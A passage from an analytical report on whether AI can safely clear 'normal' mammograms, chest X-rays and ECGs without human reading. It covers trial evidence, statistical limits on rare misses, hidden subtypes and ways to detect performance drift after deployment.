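| False alarms | 1.5% | 1.4% |

A difference of 11 interval cancers could easily be chance, but the trial gives good reason to think that this use of AI does not increase them. Radiologists also did 44% fewer readings. MASAI used the same version of Transpara as AITIC, so its results may seem to support a safety case for release.

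In MASAI, however, a radiologist still read the low-risk images. According to Sossavi and colleagues, one radiologist read examinations scoring 1 to 7 without marks from the software, one read those scoring 8 or 9 with marks, and two read those scoring 10. AITIC released the kind of examinations that a single radiologist read in MASAI. Jessie Gommers, the first author of the MASAI trial, said that the trial "does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI".

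We can estimate roughly how much that single reader contributed. Suppose MASAI, which used ordinary mammography, had released 62% of its AI group, as Córdoba did for mammography, and had missed cancers at the same rate. About six more women would then have had a cancer missed that radiologists could have found. Even if all six had been diagnosed within two years, the interval cancer rate would have been 1.66 per 1,000, still below the rate with standard reading. But the Córdoba rate is based on only two cancers. At the top of its plausible range, about 22 more women would have had a missed cancer, and if all of them were diagnosed in that time, the interval cancer rate would have been 1.96 per 1,000, above the standard rate. Release might therefore have preserved MASAI's result or reversed it, and only a trial that releases women and then counts interval cancers can show which.

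### A French test of the second reader

In France's version of double reading, one radiologist reads every mammogram and a second reads those the first called normal or benign. Yao and Chae describe a study in which Tourasse and colleagues used AI as a further check on such mammograms. The study's registry entry, reproduced by Syfrah, specifies screening images from 2015 to 2019, so that later examinations could show what happened to the women.

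Murphy, in *AI triage tool slashes breast cancer screening workloads by 77%*, describes what appears to be the same project. The researchers applied the software to 55,589 mammograms from 42,419 women, and it rated 76.6% as low risk. Of the 183 additional recalls, 12 led to a cancer diagnosis, including one in the low-risk group. Murphy attributes the recalls to the software, but they more probably came from the second radiologists, since the software would be unlikely to recall a woman it had rated as low risk.

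On that interpretation, the second reading of some 42,600 low-risk mammograms found a single cancer. If so, programmes could drop the second reader for low-risk images and miss very few cancers. This doesn't justify dropping the first reader as well, because a radiologist had already looked at these images and removed the suspicious ones. In Córdoba, where no one read the released images, the loss was about one cancer per 5,400 released mammograms. The countries and the software differ, so the comparison is only indicative, but like the MASAI result, it suggests that most of the protection comes from having one person look.

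A French prospective trial, also listed by Syfrah, is designed to test this. If the first radiologist finds a mammogram normal or benign and the MammoScreen software rates it low risk, no second radiologist will read it.

### What PRAIM can show about release

PRAIM is by far the largest source of evidence on images that AI would release, with 262,055 examinations tagged as normal. But Eisemann and colleagues did not set out to test release, and the way they ran the study makes its main results harder to interpret.

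Radiologists decided for each examination whether to use the AI-supported viewer. Some used it to read the examinations tagged as normal, then switched to their usual software for the others, partly because that software had better tools for suspicious images. The control group therefore received more of the difficult cases. The researchers had to abandon their original analysis and reweight the data to make the groups comparable. Their checks suggest that the correction worked, but random assignment would have made it unnecessary. Vara, the manufacturer, funded the study, as MedTech Dive notes.

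The overall figure of one known cancer per 5,800 tagged examinations is close to the rate for mammography in Córdoba. It combines two rather different rates:

| | Examinations tagged normal | Cancers that radiologists found among them | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-supported group | 154,891 | 20 | 1 in 7,700 |
| Control group | 107,164 | 25 | 1 in 4,300 |

The software assigned the "normal" tag the same way in both groups. One explanation for the difference is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's verdict: radiologists who saw "normal" may have looked less carefully and missed some cancers. Eisemann and colleagues suggest that the tag may work partly through this bias, by discouraging unnecessary recalls. Another is that radiologists moved the more worrying images, which were more likely to show cancer, to their usual viewer. Either way, the control group's rate is the more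 cautious estimate of what ordinary double reading would find among the released cases.

PRAIM also shows how release could benefit healthy women. Radiologists recalled 3,067 women whose examinations the software had tagged as normal, and 45 of them had cancer. That is one cancer for every 68 recalls, compared with one for about every seven across the whole study. Releasing those examinations would have spared about 3,000 women a false alarm. When the researchers simulated release, the recall rate was 15% lower in the AI-supported group than in the control group.

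Like AITIC, PRAIM has no results yet for interval cancers. Eisemann and colleagues followed each woman for at least 200 days, long enough to complete the records of cancers found at screening, and planned to analyse interval cancers after two to three years.

### Vara's certificate

On 2 September 2026, Vara announced its European certificate for release, which the company calls autonomous triage. According to The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*, at least one radiologist must read every examination that the software does not classify as clearly normal, and the certificate covers only organised population screening. It therefore excludes women who come because they have found a lump or have other symptoms. That restriction keeps cancer prevalence low and guards against one source of spectrum bias.

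The Next Web objects that PRAIM, the main study behind the certificate, didn't test AI acting alone. The study compared AI-supported double reading with standard double reading, and radiologists read every examination. The certificate may still be justified, because an independent body assessed the product and may have seen evidence that Vara has not published.

Vara does not seem to have answered the objection directly. In its press release, published by the investor VI Partners as *Vara receives world-first CE certification for autonomous AI in breast cancer screening* (2026), Vara says that PRAIM's real-world design "provided an important evidence base", but it puts more weight on its own experience in routine use. Stefan Bunk, the company's chief technology officer and one of PRAIM's authors, credits seven years of monitoring every case and the safety system that Vara built from that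 experience. Chief executive Jonas Muff argues that the algorithms' performance was never the main obstacle. According to Vara, the harder problems were that performance can change after a study ends and that the law requires continuous oversight.

A study of assisted reading such as PRAIM is suitable for estimating the harm of release, for a better reason than the company gives. The only way to count the cancers that release would miss is to have people read the images the AI would have released, and PRAIM did that on 13 times as many examinations as AITIC.

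The objection has more force against other parts of the argument:

- In PRAIM, two radiologists read the deferred examinations. The certificate requires only one. A programme that released the normal cases and also gave up double reading for the others would be making two changes at once, and the PRAIM simulation covers only the release.
- The simulation assumes that radiologists would read the deferred examinations just as they did in the study, although a list of only harder cases may make them more alert or more tired.
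- PRAIM used ordinary mammograms. Vara says that its software is certified for tomosynthesis too, the type of image on which Transpara did worse in Córdoba. It is a different product, but that result is a reason to ask for separate evidence.
- The software changed during the study. Vara updated the AI models three times, so the 45 cancers describe a series of models, and none of them need be the one on sale now.

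Monitoring alone cannot fill these gaps. It can show that a site's figures have changed from their starting values, but other evidence has to show that the starting point was safe.

### Who is using it

The certificate permits release, but programmes don't have to adopt the system, and national guidelines determine what they may do. Vara says more than half of Germany's screening programme runs on its software, but German rules still require two doctors to read each mammogram independently, according to the medical site DocCheck. Vara says programmes will not adopt autonomous triage "tomorrow", but it hopes the certificate will give guideline committees something to write rules about and make larger prospective studies possible.

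Screening programmes that have changed how they read mammograms have so far kept a person on every examination. In the Capital Region of Denmark, AI has chosen since November 2021 whether one or two radiologists read a mammogram (RSNA, *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload*). Britain is testing a similar step. Euronews' *Großbritannien startet größte KI-Studie zur schnelleren Brustkrebs-Früherkennung* (2026) reported the launch of the trial in November. It will enrol 700,000 women at 30 sites to find out whether software can replace the second reader (Yesil, 2026, *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*). The trial will measure how well one radiologist and an AI system work together, but a radiologist will still look at every woman's mammogram.

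## Can testing show that rare, dangerous findings are not being missed?

The AITIC trial counted 11 known cancers among 19,917 released examinations, enough to estimate roughly how often cancers of any kind are missed through release. It cannot show how the software handles an aggressive type that affects one woman in 10,000, because its 31,301 women would have included about three such cases. Testing can put an upper limit on the miss rate for a rare condition, but lowering that limit takes many examples of the condition.

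### The rule of three

Suppose a test of n cases finds no misses. The true miss rate p may still be above zero. If the cases are independent, the probability of seeing no misses is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that brings this probability down to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

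p ≈ 3 / n.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons, some of whom claimed to have operated without any deaths or complications. They stated the rule for n above 30.

A programme can apply the rule to all its released cases. The study of English GP patients found no clinically significant misses among the 930 chest X-rays that the software cleared, so the upper limit on the miss rate is 3 in 930, or one in 310. The true rate could therefore be higher than the one in 400 found in the NHS hospital trial. To support a claim of fewer than one miss in 5,000, a programme would need 15,000 released cases without a miss. If there were one miss, the 3 in the formula would become about 4.7, and the programme would need nearly 24,000 cases.

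The rule also applies to the examples of a single condition. The last column below assumes that one person in 10,000 has it.

| Examples tested, none missed | Upper limit on the miss rate | People screened to find that many |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 300,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 3 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 30 million |

A condition present in 1 in 10,000 examinations would have appeared about 46 times in the nationwide German mammography study, which included 461,818 examinations. Even if the software had caught every case, its true miss rate for that condition could have been 6.5%.

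A programme needs both calculations, because a system can have a low miss rate among released cases and still miss most cases of one condition. Suppose a system screens a million people and releases 60% of them, including all 100 who have the rare condition. Those 100 misses amount to only one per 6,000 released cases, so the programme could meet a target of one in 5,000 even though the system never detected the condition.

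### Hidden stratification

A high average score can also hide poor results on a subtype that nobody has labelled. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) called this hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. A label such as "lung cancer" covers tumours that look quite different, and the most common kinds largely determine the score. Serious diseases are usually rarer than mild ones, so the subtypes with poor results may well be the dangerous ones.

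One model detected 98.1% of 643 hip fractures on X-rays, but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones. Subtle fractures made up 6% of the total but about a third of the misses.

Their more worrying example was collapsed lung. A model trained on a public collection of chest X-rays scored 0.87 at detecting it, on the scale where 0.5 is guessing. A radiologist reviewing its errors noticed that many of the missed patients had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. The model scored 0.94 on patients with a drain and 0.77 on those without, so it had apparently learned, in part, to recognise the treatment. Untreated cases are the ones that can kill, but 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test had a drain, so the average mostly reflected treated patients.

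Those models are now old, but hidden subtypes remain a problem. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that the failures often do not line up with the information developers have about each image, which makes them hard to look for. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried three ways of finding them:

- Experts can list the subtypes beforehand and label the test images accordingly. This finds only the failures they thought of, and a new treatment or disease can make the list out of date.
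- Someone can review the errors and look for a pattern, as the radiologist did. A pattern in a very rare subtype may consist of one or two images.
- Software can group similar images and compare error rates between groups. For collapsed lung, 84% of the images in the low-error group had a drain, compared with 17% in the high-error group. On a collection of bone X-rays, the same method found nothing useful.

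*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) suggests one reason grouping can fail. Like many out-of-distribution detectors, grouping relies on features the model has learned, which may not capture what sets the failing images apart.

### Diseases missing from the labels

A disease that was absent from the training labels is even harder to handle. *CheXseen* (2021) trained chest X-ray models to recognise three diseases and "no disease", then showed them six other diseases. The models tended to classify the unfamiliar diseases as "no disease", so a release-or-defer system would send those patients home. The models could still detect a familiar disease when an unfamiliar one was also present, so some patients with both would reach a reader. At the time, none of the commonly used chest X-ray collections had a label for pneumomediastinum,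 a condition that can be serious, in which air leaks into the space between the lungs.

Developers can instead train a model to tell normal images from abnormal ones. *Deep Learning for Distinguishing Normal versus Abnormal Chest Radiographs* (2020) argues that building a detector for every possible abnormality is impractical, and that a general model must be tested on diseases absent from its development data before anyone relies on it. This design suits release better, because "normal" is the only verdict the system gives alone. But performance can still vary among the subtypes of "abnormal". The bone X-ray model studied by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues was of this kind, and it scored 0.98 on images showing metal implants but 0.76 on those showing worn joints.

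### "Normal" electrocardiograms

The fullest argument about rare misses concerns a much older technology, the electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. Emergency departments take an ECG from patients with chest pain, mainly to find those with a blocked heart artery, who need it reopened quickly. The American Heart Association recommends that a doctor check the ECG within ten minutes. The machine also prints its own reading, traditionally based on fixed rules rather than machine learning.

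Each ECG check interrupts a doctor who is busy with another patient, and interruptions cause errors too. Researchers have asked whether an ECG that the machine labels normal could wait until the doctor sees the patient. This is a weaker step than release, because a doctor still looks at the ECG eventually. But if the patient has a blocked artery, a delay of hours can destroy a good deal of heart muscle.

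*Accuracy of machine electrocardiogram interpretation and implementation of a de-prioritization protocol* (Stanley, Sonksen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some British emergency departments have already taken this step, and describes one in north-west England. Several North American studies support it. An early one was *Safety of Computer Interpretation of Normal Triage Electrocardiograms*, and JournalFeed's *Are Computer ECG Reads Better Than Emergency Physicians?* summarises another. The largest is *Validity of Computer-interpreted “Normal” and “Otherwise Normal” ECG* (Deutsch, Poroksy and colleagues, 2023), and *Safety and accuracy of the computer interpretation of normal ECGs at triage* (Langlois-Carbonneau, Dufresne and colleagues, 2024) is more recent.

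| Study | ECGs the machine called normal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Safety of Computer Interpretation* | 222 | One would have changed the patient's triage |
| JournalFeed | 989 | Cardiologists disagreed significantly on 60, but no patient needed an emergency artery procedure within four hours |
| Deutsch and colleagues | 2,275 | No heart attacks diagnosed |
| Langlois-Carbonneau and colleagues | 1,051 | Three patients' emergency care changed, and two of them went for an emergency artery procedure |
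| Stanley and colleagues | 153 | Two cardiologists both disagreed with the machine on nine, none of them urgent |

Applying the rule of three to the study by Deutsch and colleagues gives an upper limit of about one heart attack per 760 "normal" ECGs. Their own, more cautious limit is one in 250. Either figure would be useful to a hospital with similar patients.

Dr. Smith's ECG Blog (2024), run by the emergency physician Stephen Smith, replied that a group without a single heart attack could not possibly support the conclusion. This criticism is partly unfair, because the study included only ECGs that the machine had called normal, and a good machine would leave no heart attacks among them. But a useless machine would give the same result if few of the hospital's patients were having heart attacks. Deutsch and colleagues did not collect the abnormal ECGs, so they could not calculate sensitivity,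 which they acknowledge the safety of the approach depends on. They also did not follow patients after the visit, although 98.6% went home.

### Starting from the heart attacks

McLaren (2023) describes a study in which McLaren, Smith and two colleagues started with patients whom emergency departments had rushed to have an artery reopened, and looked back at how the machine had read their first ECGs. According to Strunk (2024), in *Emergent Cath Lab Activations with "Normal" Computer ECG Interpretations*, they reviewed all 536 such patients at several hospitals over seven years. An artery problem was responsible in 394 of them, and the machine had called the first ECG normal in 16 of those (4.1%).

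Emergency physicians recognised six of the 16 from the start. Those six reached the procedure room after a mean of 80 minutes, compared with 238 for the other ten. The numbers are small, and the six may have had clearer symptoms, so an early look at the ECG may not explain the whole difference. The study also left out patients whose blocked artery nobody treated as an emergency. Their ECGs are likely to be subtler, so the true share of "normal" readings is probably higher than 4.1%.

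The two sets of results can both be right. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 patients at a hospital have a blocked artery, and that the machine labels 4,000 of the 10,000 ECGs normal, including four from those 100 patients. The machine misses 4% of blocked arteries, but only one in 1,000 of its "normal" ECGs is wrong. A study of 2,275 "normal" ECGs at that hospital would find about two misses on average, and would find none about one time in ten.

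### What counts as a miss

The two sides also disagree about the reference standard. Most of the reassuring studies mainly measured whether a cardiologist agreed with the machine. If the machine misses a heart attack and the cardiologist later misses it too, the machine's reading counts as correct.

Whether a normal reading counts as a missed heart attack can depend on the standard used to judge it, as one patient in the study by Langlois-Carbonneau and colleagues shows. A 68-year-old woman had chest pain and an ECG that the machine called normal. The emergency physician noticed a slight abnormality, a blood test later came back positive, and she had an emergency procedure. Her final diagnosis was STEMI, a heart attack traditionally defined by a raised ST segment on the ECG. The study called that diagnosis contentious because her first ECG did not meet the formal criteria and a cardiologist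 who did not know the outcome had also read it as normal. McLaren, in *Chest pain and computer ‘normal’ ECG*, objects that the diagnosis should be judged by the patient's outcome.

From a patient's point of view, McLaren is surely right. But judging by outcome alone overstates what an immediate check would achieve, because some heart attacks leave no visible trace on the first ECG and a doctor would miss them too. Skipping the check harms the patients whom a doctor would have recognised, which in McLaren's study were the six patients, or 1.5% of the 394. Better training could raise that number, since McLaren and Smith argue that doctors can learn to see many of the signs they now overlook.

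The definition of "normal" matters as much. In *Angiographic prevalence of occlusion myocardial infarction*, 29.6% of patients with a confirmed blockage had a normal first ECG, seven times McLaren's figure. That study looked at patients without the classic ST-segment pattern and sorted their ECGs into four coarse categories. No expert reviewed the ECGs classed as normal.

A later blood test does not remove the danger of waiting. The usual test measures troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, and troponin levels take time to rise. Dr. Smith's ECG Blog describes a patient whose first troponin result was normal but whose level later passed 50,000. The upper limit for men is 26.

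### A modern AI tested by type of heart attack

*External validation of an artificial intelligence–based ECG algorithm* (Champetier, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a Korean deep learning model on 12,630 European patients with a suspected heart attack. The model would rule out a heart attack when its score was below 2%, a threshold its developers chose for 99% sensitivity. The counts below combine the study's two patient groups.

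| | Patients | Ruled out by mistake | Sensitivity in the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any heart attack | about 2,350 | 57 | 97.6% and 97.5% |
| Blocked artery | about 750 | 4 | 99.6% and 99.4% |
| Type 2 heart attack | about 450 | 32 | 93.3% and 92.6% |

In a type 2 heart attack, the heart muscle gets too little oxygen for a reason other than a clot, such as a very fast heartbeat. This type made up 5% of heart attacks in the Korean development data but about 19% in Europe, which helps explain why the model fell short of its target.

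The model would have ruled out 2,143 patients. One in 38 was having a heart attack of some kind, but only about one in 540 had a known blocked artery. A hospital might accept the system if it cared only about blocked arteries, but would not if it counted every heart attack. Champetier and colleagues conclude that an ECG alone is unlikely to rule out a heart attack. They suggest that combining the model with the troponin test may improve decisions, but call for prospective studies of this.

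Four of about 750 blocked arteries were missed, so the true miss rate for that condition is probably below 1.2%. Few studies have enough cases to support a similar estimate. *On-Device ECG and Vital-Sign Prediction of 24-Hour Mortality and Unplanned ICU Admission* reports that its model caught 10 of 11 STEMIs, but that the true miss rate could be as high as 41.3%. Detection of a subtype can also be poor in a larger test. *AI-Enabled regional tele-ECG cloud platform and improving access to cardiovascular diagnosis* reports that an ECG system in southern China flagged 98% of STEMIs but only 62 of 97 acute heart attacks.

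### Testing each dangerous condition separately

The most direct remedy is to list the conditions a programme must not miss, gather several hundred examples of each from many hospitals, and report each condition's miss rate with an upper limit. Twenty conditions with 300 examples each would take 6,000 images, whereas a programme would otherwise have to screen millions of people.

A test that allows no misses can easily fail a good system. A system that misses one example in 500 on average has only a 55% chance of getting through 300 without a miss. A larger test that allows a few misses would pass good systems more often and still reject bad ones as reliably.

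The larger weakness is that archives contain only the cases somebody diagnosed. *Artificial Intelligence Detection of Occlusive Myocardial Infarction from Electrocardiograms Interpreted as “Normal”* (Karim, Helseth and colleagues, 2025) covers 42 patients who had serious artery blockages and at least one ECG that a machine had called normal. An AI system called Queen of Hearts recognised 81% of them from the first ECG. But a patient could enter the study only if Smith, one of its authors, had recognised the heart attack on an ECG, so the study left out heart attacks that even an expert could not see. The same system had a sensitivity of 66% in an earlier validation study that Karim and colleagues cite.

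### Severity-weighted targets

A programme can also give dangerous misses more weight. For example, it might treat missing a mild condition as being as bad as 500 reviews, and missing a dangerous one as being as bad as 50,000. With several conditions, Chow's rule is to multiply the probability of each one by the weight of missing it, add up the results, and release the case if the total is less than the weight of one review.

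| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the mild condition | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Probability of the dangerous condition | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Expected cost of release, in reviews | 0.25 + 2.5 = 2.75 | 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 |
| Decision | Defer | Release |

A single score for "any abnormality" would rank patient B as riskier than patient A, so patient A might be released first. Avoiding this would help with the problem in the second Danish X-ray study, where the software had no more misses than radiologists overall but nearly twice as many critical misses.

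People have to choose the weights, and doctors will disagree about them. A weighted total can also hide worse performance on a rare lethal condition if the system improves on a common mild one. A programme should therefore also set a separate maximum miss rate for each of the worst conditions. Neither the weights nor these limits reduce the number of examples needed, because the probability of 1 in 20,000 is only as reliable as the data behind it.

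### A second model

Releasing only the cases that two systems both call normal would make misses very rare if the systems' errors were independent. Similar products do not make independent errors, and in Moscow a second product caught only a quarter of the significant misses. A system built differently may do better. Queen of Hearts learned to recognise blocked arteries from examples, while older ECG machines follow fixed rules. In the study by Karim and colleagues, the machines had called 37 first ECGs normal, and Queen of Hearts flagged 29 of them.

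That result comes from the same selected patients, and one author works for the system's manufacturer. The study also could not measure how often the second system would raise false alarms on truly normal ECGs. The system does not replace the doctor either. McLaren describes a patient with a 99% blockage, which an emergency physician recognised from the first ECG. Queen of Hearts judged that neither of the patient's two ECGs showed a blockage, the second time with high confidence.

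### Synthetic and inserted cases

When real examples are scarce, developers can draw a lesion into a normal image or generate a whole image by computer. The rule of three assumes independent cases, which these images may not be. If a developer makes 300 images by varying 30 real ones, the test still reflects only about 30 patients, and the upper limit on the miss rate stays close to 10%. The software may also respond to traces of the editing.

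Synthetic images are better at exposing a weakness than at proving safety. A developer could digitally erase the chest drain from X-rays of collapsed lungs and check whether the model's score falls. A large fall would show that the model relies on the drain, without requiring data from new patients. But a steady score would not show that the model can detect untreated collapsed lungs.

A programme can also insert real abnormal images, unannounced, into the stream of incoming cases. This tests the installed system, including the image transfer and the release threshold, and can catch a wrong setting. It adds little evidence about a rare condition if the programme keeps reusing the same few images.

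### Human readers miss rare findings too

Doctors are not required to be tested on 300 examples of every dangerous condition, so requiring it of AI may seem unreasonable. In a study by Shroyer and colleagues that REBEL EM reviews, 95 physicians read 18 difficult ECGs, nine of them from patients with a blocked artery. Emergency physicians missed 41% of the blockages and cardiologists missed 49%, while Queen of Hearts missed one of the nine.

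This is good evidence that doctors find such ECGs hard, but weak evidence that the AI is better. The AI missed one of nine cases, so its true miss rate could plausibly be above 40%, about the same as the physicians'. The researchers also chose the ECGs by hand, half of them from patients with a blockage, and the physicians had almost no information about the patients.

Even a system that clearly beats doctors on average could cause harm when it releases cases, because it may miss different patients than they do. Suppose doctors would miss 40 of 100 patients with blocked arteries, and the software releases only ten of the 100. Releasing those ten does no additional harm if doctors would have missed them all anyway, but if doctors would have caught them, ten more patients are missed. In that case, the software has deferred all 40 patients whom doctors would miss, and they benefit only if deferral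 makes the doctor look harder.

To settle the question, a study would have to run the software on every case while doctors read the same cases as usual, without seeing its results. Follow-up would then establish which patients had each dangerous condition, regardless of the doctor's reading or the software's output. The answer depends on the share of patients with that condition whom the software would have released but the doctor caught. If one "normal" ECG in 1,000 comes from a patient with a blocked artery, 100,000 "normal" ECGs would include about 100 such cases, enough to estimate that share reasonably well. US emergency departments see more than nine million patients with chest pain a year, so such a study is feasible for ECGs.

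To test for a condition found in one screened person in 10,000, researchers would have to use archived examples. They should mix a few of these into a large set of normal images and have people read the whole set at their usual speed, because readers who expect a rare disease in every second image will look for it harder than they do at work.

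## How would a programme notice that the system had become unsafe?

A good trial can show that release was safe up to the day the trial ended. After that, a new X-ray machine, a software update or a change in who attends may make the system miss more cancers. Radiologists find some of the cancers it misses, and the programme can count them, but only while radiologists still read the cases the system calls normal.

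### Results that come years late

If the system clears a woman who has cancer, she learns of it when she notices a symptom or attends the next screening round, which in Britain is three years later. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's mammography AI on past NHS screening and had to follow women for up to 39 months to learn who had cancer. Even then, the screening services' records of interval cancers (those found between rounds) were incomplete, and the researchers added known cases to match the officially reported rates. They also left out women with neither a cancer diagnosis nor a later screen, so women who stop attending are the hardest to learn about.

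Interval cancers are also a weak signal. Suppose a programme releases 60% of women, and the miss rate among them doubles from 0.5 to 1 per 1,000. That adds 0.3 missed cancers per 1,000 women screened. The MASAI trial found 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women with standard reading. If every additional miss came to light within two years, the rate would rise to 2.06. The programme would have to follow about 130,000 women to have an 80% chance of noticing the rise, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

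A region that screens 50,000 women a year would need more than four and a half years to notice the higher miss rate, including the two-year wait. By then the system would have released about 137,000 women at that rate, including nearly 70 with a cancer that it would previously have deferred.

### Signals that arrive sooner

| Signal | When it arrives | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
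| Scores and release rate | Same day | A change that moves most scores | A fall in the scores of cancers alone |
| Equipment records | Same day | That a machine or its software has changed | Whether the change matters |
| Recall rate | Days or weeks | A change in the deferred cases or their readers | Misses among released cases |
| Detection rate | Weeks | A large loss of cancers | A small loss |
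| Interval cancers | Months or years | Cancers that screening missed | Whether the system is safe today |

The release rate is the easiest figure to watch, but it barely changes when the system misses more cancers, because nearly everyone screened is healthy. Suppose a system screens 10,000 women, 80 of whom have cancer, and releases 60% of the healthy women. If its sensitivity falls from 95% to 90%, it releases eight women with cancer instead of four. The miss rate among released cases doubles, but the release rate rises only from 59.56% to 59.60%.

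DeepHealth, a company that sells mammography AI, found that the share of examinations its software flagged as suspicious stayed stable over a year, and concluded that the software had not drifted significantly. The stable share is good evidence against a general shift in scores, but it does not show that the software was still finding as many cancers.

The detection rate does fall when the system misses more cancers, but it varies too much to show a small loss quickly. In the example with the doubled miss rate, detection might fall from 7.0 to 6.7 per 1,000 women. A programme would need to screen about 470,000 women to have an 80% chance of noticing that drop. The two NHS services that later ran Google's system saw 10,878 women in about ten weeks, so together they would need roughly eight years.

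Control charts make better use of such numbers. *Detecting Performance Drift in AI Models for Medical Image Analysis* (Prathapan, Samala and colleagues, 2026) applies one called CUSUM (cumulative sum). It adds up the differences between what a programme observes and what it expected, usually after subtracting a small allowance for chance, and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. One week with a release rate of 61% instead of 60% means little, but ten such weeks in a row may trigger the alarm. The chart still cannot detect misses that nobody has recorded.

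### Drift in working programmes

The Scottish study by DeVries and colleagues shows how an equipment change can escape attention. The region used five mammography machines of the same make and model, and the researchers knew of no differences between them. The AI's recall rate jumped on different dates on different machines, although its threshold was fixed. The technical data stored with each image showed that the jumps coincided with a software upgrade. Before the upgrade, the AI would have recalled 8% to 13% of women a month, and afterwards 24% to 39%. The first human reader's recall rate and accuracy hardly changed, so radiologists would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

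The manufacturer had to set separate thresholds for the old and new software. Too few women with cancer had attended since the upgrade to set the new threshold reliably, so the manufacturer needed 35 additional cancer cases. Noticing a shift can therefore take much less data than correcting it.

Google's system had a similar problem in London. Kelly and colleagues set its threshold for each service using images from around 2016. Between November 2023 and February 2024 they ran it at 12 sites, on 9,266 eligible cases, without showing its results to the radiologists. The system acted as an independent reader that could recommend recall, so the study did not test release. After about two weeks, the researchers compared its recall rate with the first reader's and reset the thresholds.

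| | Service 1 | Service 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AI recall rate, original threshold | 11.3% | 12.3% |
| First reader, same period | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| AI recall rate, new threshold | 6.7% | 10% |
| First reader, same period | 4.7% | 4.7% |

The target was for the AI to recall at most two percentage points more women than the first reader. After the reset, the AI only just met that target at service 1, but at service 2 its recall rate was still more than five percentage points above the first reader's.

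The software still ranked cases well, scoring 0.98 (where 0.5 is guessing) both on the old images and in London, but the threshold no longer suited the scores it gave each case. Kelly and colleagues attribute this to several changes, including newer machines and human readers who had become more reluctant to recall. In the older data, the AI had already recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer Hologic machine, compared with 6.3% on its predecessor. The Scottish study used the newer machine but tested a different company's AI.

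The team noticed the problem quickly because the AI was recalling two to three times as many women as the readers did. If the scores had moved the other way, a release system would have released more women, and that increase would have been the main warning. A large increase would be hard to overlook, but a small one might not stand out because the women attending varied considerably from week to week.

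An update to the AI itself can have the same effect. *Beyond overall accuracy* (2026), a paper on tuberculosis screening, describes a new version of a Lunit chest X-ray product that raised the median score from 0.35 to 0.61. At the old threshold, specificity fell from 45.8% to 23.1%. The paper recommends locking the software version, running each new version in the background before relying on it, resetting the threshold, and having a plan for returning to the previous version.

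### Correcting the scores automatically

Collecting enough new cancer diagnoses to reset a threshold could take months. *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* (Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method that needs no diagnoses. It adjusts the scores from a new machine so that their distribution matches the old machine's. If 60% of cases scored below 0.2 on the old machine and 60% score below 0.3 on the new one, the method converts 0.3 to 0.2, and it converts every other score in the same way.

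In tests on mammograms, 250 cases from the new machine were enough. On the machine with the worst shift, the sum of sensitivity and specificity rose from 1.295 to 1.651, where 1 is guessing and 2 is perfect.

The method assumes that the prevalence of cancer has stayed roughly the same. If a programme starts inviting older women, more of the women screened will have cancer, so some scores should rise. Matching would pull those scores back down, and the system might release some of the cancers. Roschewitz and colleagues therefore advise against automatic correction when the cause of a shift is unclear, and suggest a delay of a few days so that a person can investigate. The method also keeps cases in the same order, so it cannot help if the software has become worse at telling cancers from healthy breasts.

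### Re-reading a random sample

A programme can find misses among released cases directly by having people read some of them. The number they need to read depends on the size of the change the programme wants to notice.

Suppose the miss rate doubles from 0.5 to 1 per 1,000, and assume for now that the auditors find every cancer. If they re-read 1,000 released cases, they should expect to find an average of 0.5 cancers at the old rate and one at the new rate, a difference too small to detect. If they re-read 18,000, they should expect nine and 18. The programme could then raise an alarm if they find 15 or more. That threshold would trigger a false alarm about 4% of the time at the old rate and detect the doubled rate about 79% of the time.

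The number stays about the same however large the programme is, so it burdens small programmes most. The table assumes a release rate of 60%.

| Women screened a year | Cases released | Share to re-read to notice within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 12,000 | Not possible: reading every case would take 18 months |
| 100,000 | 60,000 | 30% |
| 1,000,000 | 600,000 | 3% |

If one radiologist would otherwise have read each case, the last column is also the share of the saved labour that the audit uses up. The share is half that if two would have read it. A programme of 100,000 women would therefore give up 15% to 30% of the saving and still need a year to notice the problem. In that year it would release about 60 women with cancer instead of 30, and the audit would find about 18 of the 60. To notice within three months, the programme would have to re-read more cases than it had released. Small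 programmes would do better to pool their audits, provided that they use the same software and similar machines.

An audit can also test whether the miss rate is below a fixed limit. In *TRUST*, Shafie, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) do this with an exact formula, the Clopper–Pearson bound, at 99% confidence. If auditors find nine cancers in 18,000 cases, the upper bound on the miss rate is 1.04 per 1,000. Shafie and colleagues stress that the calculation must count cases, not images, because one woman's four images are not independent tests, and treating them as independent would make the result look more certain than it is.

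Their results show that a small collection of cases can prove little. At a target sensitivity of 98%, their best model could release 19.74% of 5,997 Canadian cases, or about 1,184. Even if none of those had contained a cancer, the 99% upper confidence bound on the rate of missed cancers would have been about one in 257 released cases.

### Auditors who almost never see a cancer

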